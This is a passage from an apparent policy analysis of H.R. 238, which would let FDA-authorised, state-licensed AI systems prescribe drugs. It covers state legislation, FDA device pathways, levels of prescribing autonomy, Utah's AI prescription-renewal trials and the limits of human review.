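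It became the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, a draft for the House Appropriations Committee. House lawmakers advanced it on 24 March, after a hearing where only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, wanted a trained human to act as "a safety check", especially while the models were so new.

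Neither bill passed. Both were still in the House in late March, near the usual end of each state's session, so their failure is only modest evidence of how legislators would vote with more time. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has since posted a version of the template as its *Clinical AI Services Act*. Nonalgorithmic expects licensing bills in more states in 2027. Opposition is also organising. In *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, clinicians warn that the template could hand their responsibilities to autonomous systems.

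The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a narrower form of authorisation. According to Nonalgorithmic, its October 2026 framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to operate "in a defined clinical capacity" and adds that this is not a licence to practise medicine. A statute on the AMA's model could authorise an AI only to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. Such a statute would satisfy condition (A) just as well as the Cicero licence would, and it fits the bill's wording slightly better because H.R. 238 also concerns what a technology may do.

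### States that keep decisions with humans

Many states have moved towards restricting clinical AI. The law firm Cooley's review *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) concluded "probably not" because of this trend in state laws. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reported that the trend continued in 2026, with states again restricting autonomous clinical decisions and requiring providers to tell patients about AI.

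Few of these laws are about drugs. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Other states have stopped AI agents from using medical titles (a subject mentioned in Healthcare Innovation's *States Putting More Scrutiny on Patient-Facing AI Use Cases*). A title law restricts what an AI may be called, so on its own it might not stop the AI from prescribing under another name.

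Texas Senate Bill 1188 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient and stay within the scope of their own licence, according to the AMA. The practitioner must review the AI's records and make the final medical decision, as Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare* explains, so the bill doesn't authorise the AI itself to prescribe. An Ohio bill from November 2025 would go further and prohibit AI from making diagnoses or therapeutic decisions, Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. Choosing a drug is a therapeutic decision, so the Ohio bill would presumably rule out an AI prescriber.

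Arizona requires a human to review any insurance denial made with AI's help, according to PYMNTS, but that rule covers payment for care, not prescribing. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with active sandboxes, which, like Utah's, relax rules for a test. Having a sandbox does not mean that a state has let AI prescribe. If one of these states used a waiver to do so, the waiver would raise the same doubt under H.R. 238 as Doctronic's, unless the sandbox law specifically covered prescribing.

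H.R. 238 treats a state that bans AI prescribing the same as one that has never considered it. Neither has a statute authorising it, so neither meets condition (A). A ban mainly means that later legislators would have to repeal it or write an exception to authorise AI prescribing.

### Whether states should decide

States already decide who may prescribe, and they have the boards, inspectors and disciplinary procedures to enforce those decisions. H.R. 238 would keep that arrangement and allow experiments that a single state can correct. Utah, for example, originally let Doctronic seek lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 within each group of drugs before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. A mistake in Utah mostly affects the state's own residents, and a national regulator would find it harder to change course during a test.

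State-by-state authorisation would protect patients unevenly. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that hospitals should expect "a patchwork set of regulatory frameworks" over the next one to two years. He pointed out that nobody has settled how accurate a high-risk system must be, whether 95 percent or 70. State legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July governors in 22 states had signed 33 into law. Different state rules are easier to defend for nurses, whose training and workplaces differ, than for one piece of software that would run identically everywhere and repeat any error, such as missing a dangerous drug interaction, in every state.

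Companies could also seek out the most permissive state. The January version of the Cicero Institute's template would make this easier, because it would require a regulator to license any company that has an unrestricted authorisation for similar services from another state. The regulator could refuse only on limited grounds, such as finding the other state's rules "materially less protective of patient safety". If many states adopted the template, the first state's approval of a product would largely decide whether the others licensed it.

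How strong this objection is depends heavily on the phrase "the State involved", which H.R. 238 does not define. If it means the patient's state, a licence from Idaho would not let an AI treat patients in California, and a lenient state would mainly put its own residents at risk. If authorisation by the pharmacy's state is enough, a company could pair its AI with a mail-order pharmacy in a permissive state and ship drugs across the country. Congress could mostly prevent this by replacing the phrase with "the State in which the patient is located". The FDA requirement would also set some national minimum, though how much it would guarantee is a separate question.

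Some AI companies have lobbied federal officials for a single national licence, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. Under H.R. 238, they would still have to persuade each state legislature separately to authorise AI prescribing.

### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers onerous. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on AI and consumer protection, which Colorado replaced in the second quarter of 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override state laws by passing a national framework,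 but it had not done so when Healthcare Innovation interviewed Mazur, a policy expert who thought it unlikely that it would.

Even a successful federal challenge to state restrictions would do little to help an AI prescriber under H.R. 238. If a court struck down a state's ban on AI treatment decisions, the state would have no law on the subject, but condition (A) requires a law that grants permission.

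An act of Congress that barred states from regulating AI at all might void licensing statutes as well as bans, because a licence regulates AI by attaching conditions to its use. H.R. 238 would then require a kind of state statute that federal law no longer allowed. Congress could avoid this by exempting professional licensing from any such act, or by dropping condition (A) from H.R. 238 and creating the national licence that the companies want.

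## What FDA authorisation would and would not establish

Condition (B) is the only national standard in H.R. 238. A state could set low requirements of its own for AI prescribers, but the AI would still need FDA authorisation under section 510(k), 513, 515 or 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The evidence needed varies widely between those sections, and the bill does not require the authorisation to be for prescribing.

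### When software counts as a medical device

The four sections apply to medical devices (section 564 also covers drugs), so an AI can meet condition (B) only if it is a device. Under the Act, a device is roughly a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. The maker's intention matters more than the technology. A general chatbot that answers questions about lisinopril may not be a device, but the same model probably is one if a company sells it as a way to renew lisinopril prescriptions.

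Congress took some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, out of the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The law firm guide Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) covers the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
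2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional, not a patient.
4. The professional can check the basis for its advice and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's chart, suggests lisinopril to a doctor and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four. An AI that sends its own orders to the pharmacy could not meet them all, because no professional receives its advice or checks the reasons for it.

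In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It now chooses not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, since many of the old policies remained. The revision did little to loosen the rules for patient software, because the FDA's existing policies still apply to it if it meets the device definition.

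Software outside the definition could never meet condition (B), because the FDA would have nothing to authorise. This matters little, since a doctor who takes the software's advice is still the prescriber. The condition has more effect on devices that the FDA knowingly allows to be used without authorisation. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data on digital health products without premarket authorisation. An AI prescriber in that pilot would operate with the agency's consent but would not count as a practitioner under H.R. 238. A "breakthrough" designation would not be enough either, because it speeds up the FDA's review without replacing it.

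### Clearance by comparison

The FDA has let about 1,600 AI devices onto the market, most through section 510(k), according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). A company that takes this route first chooses a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on the market. It must show that its product has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. It sends the comparison to the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. Laboratory tests and software checks are often enough, and most submissions contain no clinical trial.

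UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, comes closer to prescribing than anything else cleared through this route. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose using the clinician's rule.

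UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation and tests in which patients and clinicians tried the product's critical tasks. The clearance is therefore decent evidence that people can use UpDoc safely and that it matches d-Nav, but it provides no new evidence that UpDoc improves patients' diabetes.

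### Why the first AI prescriber would need another route

UpDoc and d-Nav adjust the dose of a drug that a clinician has chosen, within limits the clinician has set. An autonomous prescriber would choose the drug and set the limits itself. Because that is a different intended use, the FDA could not clear it by comparison with either device, however similar the software. No authorised device seems to prescribe on its own, so the first to do so would have no predicate, meaning no existing device to compare it with.

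The FDA has some room to interpret its device categories broadly. For example, it regulates UpDoc under a rule for calculators that predict lung function. But UpDoc needed a predicate with the same intended use, and a company whose AI renews prescriptions without a doctor would struggle to find one.

A new kind of device with no predicate automatically falls into Class III, the highest of the FDA's three risk classes. Under the De Novo process in section 513, the company can ask the agency to move it to Class I or II. The company describes the risks, proposes ways to control them, and supplies evidence, often including a clinical study, that those controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it usually writes "special controls", such as particular tests or warnings, that later products of the same type must also meet.

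An AI that renewed lisinopril and a few other low-risk drugs might qualify for De Novo classification. The FDA could write special controls that required the company to compare the AI's decisions with clinicians' and the AI to check for pregnancy before each renewal. The product could then serve as a predicate, so the next company could use section 510(k) and show only that its AI was equivalent and met the controls. The FDA's first decision would therefore largely set the standard for all later AI prescribers, and a weak first study would do lasting damage by lowering that standard.

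Premarket approval under section 515 is stricter. The company must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for its own product, normally with clinical trials, and it can't rely on a rival's approval. The FDA also examines how the company makes the device and may consult an outside panel. An AI that started patients on warfarin without supervision could well need this approval. The route would also affect whether an injured patient could sue the manufacturer.

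Section 564 requires the least evidence. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency, such as a pandemic, justifies the use of unapproved products. The FDA can then authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. In a flu pandemic, an AI that prescribed antivirals to people who couldn't reach a doctor might qualify on early data. Under H.R. 238, it would have the same standing as an AI with full premarket approval while its emergency authorisation lasted.

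### The gap in condition (B)

In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo pathway to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading the images. Suppose the FDA has cleared a similar AI for that use only, and a state then passes a statute that lets it prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug. The statute satisfies condition (A). Whether the AI meets condition (B) depends on how a court reads the word "cleared".

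On the broad reading, it does, because the FDA has cleared the technology and the bill requires no more than that. In AGORA's copy of the text, condition (B) omits the phrase "to prescribe the drug involved", which appears in condition (A), and courts often treat such a difference between neighbouring clauses as deliberate. The result is also defensible, because the FDA would check that the product works and the state would decide what it may do. Doctors' licences work a bit like this, since a state licenses physicians without testing them on every drug.

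On the narrow reading, the FDA always clears a device for a particular use, so an AI cleared to read eye images is not cleared to prescribe. In its letter to UpDoc's maker, the FDA (2025) found the software equivalent to its predicate "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". Evidence that an AI can spot damaged blood vessels in the eye is almost no help in judging whether it will notice that a patient's kidneys are too weak for metformin. Congress would have had little reason to require a federal review that had no bearing on prescribing.

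Doctors can lawfully use devices for purposes the FDA never reviewed, and the devices keep their clearance. Supporters of the broad reading can cite this practice, but the law allows it because a doctor takes responsibility for judging whether the new use makes sense. Under H.R. 238 the device would take the doctor's place, leaving nobody to make that judgement.

The narrow reading makes more sense of the bill, and the broad one fits its wording better. A court could go either way.

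Ordinary device law closes part of the gap. Software that only reads eye images can't write prescriptions unless someone adds that function. If the manufacturer adds it, the product has a new intended use and needs a new FDA submission. Without one, the modified version is not cleared and fails condition (B) on either reading.

Products that already do something close to prescribing are a harder case. UpDoc calculates insulin doses and talks to patients. If a state authorised it by statute to prescribe insulin, its existing clearance would be enough on the broad reading. But the FDA reviewed UpDoc only as a way of carrying out a clinician's plan, and never considered whether the software could decide that a patient needed insulin.

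Congress could close the gap by adding "for an intended use that includes prescribing the drug involved" to the end of condition (B). The eye-image AI would then clearly fail the condition, and so would UpDoc until its maker obtained a broader authorisation. A further clause should require the AI to operate within the terms of its authorisation. Otherwise a company could obtain authorisation for an AI that prescribes under a doctor's review and then remove the doctor in a state that allowed it.

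Under the amendment, the FDA would have to consider lists of drugs, and each addition could require another submission. The agency could reduce this burden by grouping similar drugs or by agreeing to some additions in advance.

### Software that changes after the FDA has reviewed it

A company normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a pacemaker than for software that is updated monthly, so the FDA lets a company include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative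 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

UpDoc's plan allows six categories of change, including new insulin products, support for more languages, and updates to the maximum dose that a clinician can set. Every updated version must pass all of its tests. The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, meaning that the same readings under the same plan always produce the same dose.

The maker of an AI built on a large language model couldn't easily make that promise, because the model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The maker may also license the model from another company, which can change it at any time. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate now for fixed versions and advance notice of changes. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it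 confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

Under H.R. 238, an unapproved update could invalidate an AI's prescriptions. If the update changed the model so much that the product needed a new submission, the version in use would arguably no longer be "cleared". The AI would then stop being a practitioner, and its orders would be invalid under section 503(b). Pharmacists would have no way of knowing this, but they could face prosecution for dispensing misbranded drugs. A public FDA register of valid software versions, which pharmacy systems could check automatically, would help.

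### What the FDA has authorised so far

In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. After the agency published its discussion paper in August, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices.

*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, nevertheless describes UpDoc as the first cleared device software with a patient-facing language model. The disagreement may be over what counts as such software. The FDA's summary of UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model, and the clinician's fixed rule determines the dose. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol. If that is right, UpDoc is a precedent for letting a language model talk to patients about their medicine, but it offers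 little support for letting the model choose the medicine.

Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument works better for the company's doctors than for its software, since the FDA regulates X-ray machines even though states license the radiologists who use them. Bressman argues that the Utah programme meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance, and the decision-support criteria support that conclusion once doctors stop reviewing each renewal. Doctronic has a better case while doctors still review them, although its chatbot also deals directly with patients.

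H.R. 238 would complicate Doctronic's position. Calling an AI a "practitioner" would support the idea that the AI's work is medical practice, but the bill would apply that term only to an AI the FDA had authorised.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper with its fullest account of how it might review such products. It followed meetings on generative AI that the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee held in November 2024 and November 2025. The paper places each AI function on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Products that act more independently and whose errors could do more harm would need more evidence.

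The FDA's risk grid includes autonomous prescribing among its examples. According to Innolitics, the agency rates an AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that advises a patient on adjusting insulin also ranks high, even though it only gives information. The grid distinguishes between uses far more finely than the bill's condition (B), which treats every authorised AI alike. But Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to its three device classes. A company with a strep-throat prescriber still can't tell whether it would qualify for De Novo or need premarket approval.

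The FDA proposes testing the products in a way modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. A company would first run its finished product, not just the underlying model, through a large set of simulated cases. These could test whether the AI notices drug interactions, calculates doses correctly for patients with poor kidney function, and hands over cases it can't manage. Sending too many or too few patients to a doctor would count as a failure.

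The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from testing the AI on past patients' records to a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients as the AI treats them. Between these is "shadow deployment", where the AI makes decisions about current patients but nobody acts on those decisions. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case, but it probably should for an autonomous prescriber, at least at first. Past records can show whether the AI agrees with doctors, but not what happens to patients who answer its questions badly and then take the drugs it prescribes.

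The FDA suggests comparing an AI with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). For renewals, these standards could give very different results. A busy doctor may approve a lisinopril renewal after a glance at the chart, while a panel with time to study the case might first want a blood test. An AI could match the busy doctor and still miss things that the panel would catch. The agency also raised the possibility of testing a clinician and an AI as a team, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), but good results for a team would be weak evidence of how well the AI prescribes alone.

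The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies win FDA clearance, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one fixed version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring catches failures that no one could have predicted. The criticism is fair, but monitoring works only when done properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were looser than they should be and that vendors did not always keep their products working well. Under H.R. 238, an AI could start prescribing as soon as the FDA authorised it, so patients would be exposed to the extra uncertainty until monitoring reduced it.

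None of this is policy yet. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supported the grid in principle but wanted the FDA to refine it. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only several years later.

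### Proposals for a new federal pathway

Several experts think the existing routes suit AI clinicians badly. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed that regulators oversee clinical AI much as they oversee doctors, with supervised practice and regular reassessment. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they consider current device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI. Google develops such AI, so it has a stake in the rules. The FDA drew on their article, and on a licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in the medical journal *JAMA*, when it wrote its discussion paper.

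In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (2026), another physician, Bertalan Mesko, discusses a 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint arguing that AI could eventually make medical decisions independently, provided that a new regulatory framework defined its responsibilities. Mesko would also want prospective studies showing that patients do at least as well as under established practice, and expects those studies alone to take years.

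Bressman wants common national standards and a central authority to apply them, but doubts that the FDA intends to be that authority. He also thinks a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful test, because models can do very well on exam questions and still invent facts or give in to a patient's wishes. The FDA's simulated cases would partly address this objection, since they include attempts to pressure or manipulate the AI.

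Regulators could probably assess an AI's general competence better through a new licence than through device law, which starts from a specific intended use. But a new licence would take much longer to create. The FDA can already use its De Novo process to write tailored requirements for a new kind of product, so it could authorise a narrow system for renewing prescriptions without waiting for Congress. A broader system that diagnosed many conditions and chose among hundreds of drugs would be much harder to handle through that process.

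The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. If Congress did create a separate pathway for clinical AI, it would also have to amend H.R. 238, because condition (B) covers only the four existing sections. Without that change, an AI that had passed a demanding new licensing process could fail the condition, while the eye-image AI could still meet it on the broad reading.

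## Degrees of autonomy, from advice to unsupervised prescribing

H.R. 238 would treat an AI the same whether doctors check all of its orders or none of them. Utah has organised its trials around how much doctors check. In each prescribing trial, doctors start by reviewing every order and may later review only a sample if the AI does well.

### Six degrees

An AI could be involved in a lisinopril prescription in at least six ways, in rising order of autonomy:

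1. The AI advises a clinician, who decides and writes the order.
2. The AI drafts the order, which has no effect until a clinician signs it.
3. The AI decides on the order, but the system holds it until a clinician has reviewed it.
4. The order goes straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it afterwards, perhaps when the patient has already taken the first tablets.
5. Orders go straight to the pharmacy, and clinicians check only a sample of them.
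6. Nobody routinely reviews the orders. A clinician sees a case only if the AI escalates it or someone complains.

Signing a draft and reviewing a held order can look identical on a screen, but in principle a doctor who signs a draft makes the decision, while a reviewer only chooses whether to stop one the AI has made. Autonomous prescribing, in which no human reviews the individual order before it reaches the pharmacy, starts at the fourth degree.

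The bill does not mention these degrees of autonomy. If an AI only advises or drafts, the doctor is the prescriber and the bill changes nothing. Once the AI makes the decision, it could count as the practitioner, even if a doctor can still block the order. The bill would matter most when the AI issues orders without review, because those are hard to treat as a doctor's prescriptions under current law. A state could also authorise an AI that no clinician routinely checks without going through the more supervised stages first, provided the FDA had authorised the product.

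### How Doctronic handles a renewal

Doctronic's programme went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), a few weeks before the state announced it. The agreement, in the Utah Department of Commerce's copy, incorporates the company's proposal, which describes the patient's path:

1. The patient opens a free account. Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state.
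2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, partly so that nobody can collect extra refills through several accounts.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity. If it can't, the patient gets an email address for technical support.
4. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
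5. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due.
6. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug.
7. The order goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

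The AI must escalate a case if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth. Dinsmore says the charge is $4 per renewal, though the agreement sets no price.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, and the state has since removed two. Lisinopril, metformin and the antidepressant sertraline are on the list, but warfarin is not. The total slightly overstates the programme's reach, because it includes melatonin, vitamin E and ibuprofen, which people can buy without a prescription.

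According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion still allows some drugs that call for laboratory tests. The memo proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban should have current laboratory results on file before longer-term renewals, and see a doctor after about 90 days. If a patient reported unusual bruising or a planned operation, the AI would have to escalate the case. The memo also proposed banning autonomous renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids. If Doctronic adopted these rules, the AI would have much less autonomy with apixaban than with lisinopril, which seems right because a bleed can kill quickly.

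### Which phase Doctronic has reached

The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each approved renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic would therefore move from the third degree of autonomy to the fifth, but the agreement doesn't allow it to reach the sixth.

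Published accounts differ, partly because the state changed the terms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the original figure of 250 patients. Dinsmore describes 250 renewals in each drug class followed by sampling of about 10%, omitting the middle phase. The count by class matches the state's revised rule for drug groups, which still requires the Utah Office of AI Policy to approve any move to the second phase. The office's list of contract changes doesn't mention the later phases, so the review of the next 1,000 patients presumably still applies.

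The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups the state means, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all the drugs can reach the second phase. Common blood-pressure drugs could get there long before glaucoma drops do.

In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, and Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It doesn't seem to have done so, since a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in Tanner's account from November. The trial was probably still in its first phase in early December. When Utah launched the programme, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills", which describes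 the trial's intended final stage better than what it has done so far.

### The other Utah trials

Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, mainly antidepressants. The company signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. It charges $19 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The AI can't start treatment, change doses, or renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives). It must hand over the case at once if there are certain signs, including suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy and severe side effects, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement.

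August AI also renews existing prescriptions. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes three trials that Utah announced on 5 October 2026, covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. August AI's trial seems to be the one for renewals. It follows the state's general rules for refill trials, so a doctor must review each order before release in the first phase. Expect Fitness runs the physical therapy trial, which involves exercises and symptom checks but no prescribing.

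Nolla Health's acne trial is the only one that covers initial prescriptions. The AI may diagnose mild cases and choose among listed creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but it may not order oral drugs. It must block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, two independent doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.

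The three trials with published review terms compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 250 prescriptions in each drug group (originally 250 patients) | First 250 requests | Every prescription, across hundreds of cases |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusion |
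| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Doctronic's agreement lists concordance with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum score, so the state has a lot of discretion over when the company may advance. Nolla's threshold is lower than Legion's even though its AI has the harder task. The lower threshold is defensible because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed antidepressant, and because doctors often differ over first treatments.

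Utah also signed contracts in October with two hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes them and other companies as testing tools and reporting back to the state. The state does not name either one among the companies running refill or treatment trials. The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators at the same time, so the two hospital systems will probably check other companies' AI rather than let their own prescribe. The state plans for auditing firms and academic health organisations to examine records of the AI's decisions, with identifying details removed, and to stress-test its safeguards.

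### Why starting a drug is a different decision

Suppose a 30-year-old patient tells a doctor about two months of low mood and poor sleep. The doctor first has to work out whether this is depression, since an underactive thyroid, heavy drinking and bipolar disorder can look like it. Missing bipolar disorder would be serious because an antidepressant can trigger mania. If it is depression, the doctor and patient choose talking therapy, a drug or both. They settle on sertraline, and the doctor sets a low starting dose and arranges an early check for side effects and suicidal thoughts.

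A year later the patient is well and the refills have run out. An AI renewing the prescription starts with someone else's diagnosis and a year of evidence that the patient tolerates sertraline.

Doctronic has argued that renewing a long-standing blood-pressure drug when nothing has changed "doesn't require much clinical judgement", according to Medical Economics (2026). That's fair, but most of the work is confirming that nothing has changed. If the patient recently barely slept and spent wildly for a week, the original diagnosis may have been wrong. An AI that asked only about side effects would miss this and extend the mistake by up to 90 days.

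The two decisions also carry different risks when the AI is unsure. If it declines to start sertraline and refers the patient to a doctor, the patient waits longer for treatment but faces no new risk from a drug. If it declines a renewal and no doctor is free, the patient may run out of tablets. Stopping sertraline suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the depression may return. An AI that escalates every doubtful renewal is therefore safe only if a doctor reviews the case quickly.

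Initial prescribing is also harder to test than renewal. A renewal request mostly ends in a yes or a no, so researchers can count how often the AI and a doctor agree. But when starting treatment, two good doctors might choose different antidepressants for the same patient, or one might suggest therapy alone, and neither would be wrong. The agreement rate would therefore be less informative for initial prescriptions.

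Nolla's trial avoids much of this difficulty by limiting what the AI decides. The condition is visible, the list of drugs is short, and creams rarely do lasting damage. The AI still has to diagnose the condition, and rosacea, for example, can look like acne. Success would be reasonable evidence for letting AI treat other minor skin conditions, but weak evidence for letting it start patients on sertraline. Success in the renewal trials would be even weaker evidence for a state law that let AI start treatment, although such a law would count as state authorization under H.R. 238.

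### Whether human review stays meaningful

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial. The board had learned of the agreement late, and its chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state had in effect told members they had no say. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the request. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that a doctor reviewed every refill decision, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

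That defence depends on the quality of the review. A doctor who has approved 300 sensible renewals in a row will find it hard to check the next one critically. This over-reliance on a machine that is usually right is known as automation bias, and it gets worse as the machine improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to find. The doctor also works mainly from what the AI has collected. If the AI never asked about a planned operation, the record may contain nothing to prompt the doctor to ask.

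Reviewing 20,000 renewals a month at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, which is full-time work for four doctors. If a doctor costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up Doctronic's entire $4 fee, so the company has a reason to want quick reviews. It also can advance only when its doctors agree with its AI, so it shouldn't be the sole judge of how often they do. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the early results, although the state has begun an independent review.

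The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. This weakens the complaint that AI renewals would replace careful medical judgement, but it also weakens the state's reassurance about human sign-off, because clinicians in the trial may sign with just as little review.

Supporters of lighter review can reply that checking a sample of renewals carefully is better than checking all of them quickly. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals. At 2,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains 100 cases and has about a 10% chance of including at least one such error. At 20,000 renewals a month, the sample contains 1,000 cases and the chance rises to about 63%. Higher volume therefore makes sampling more likely to expose a flaw, while also making it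 harder to review every renewal well.

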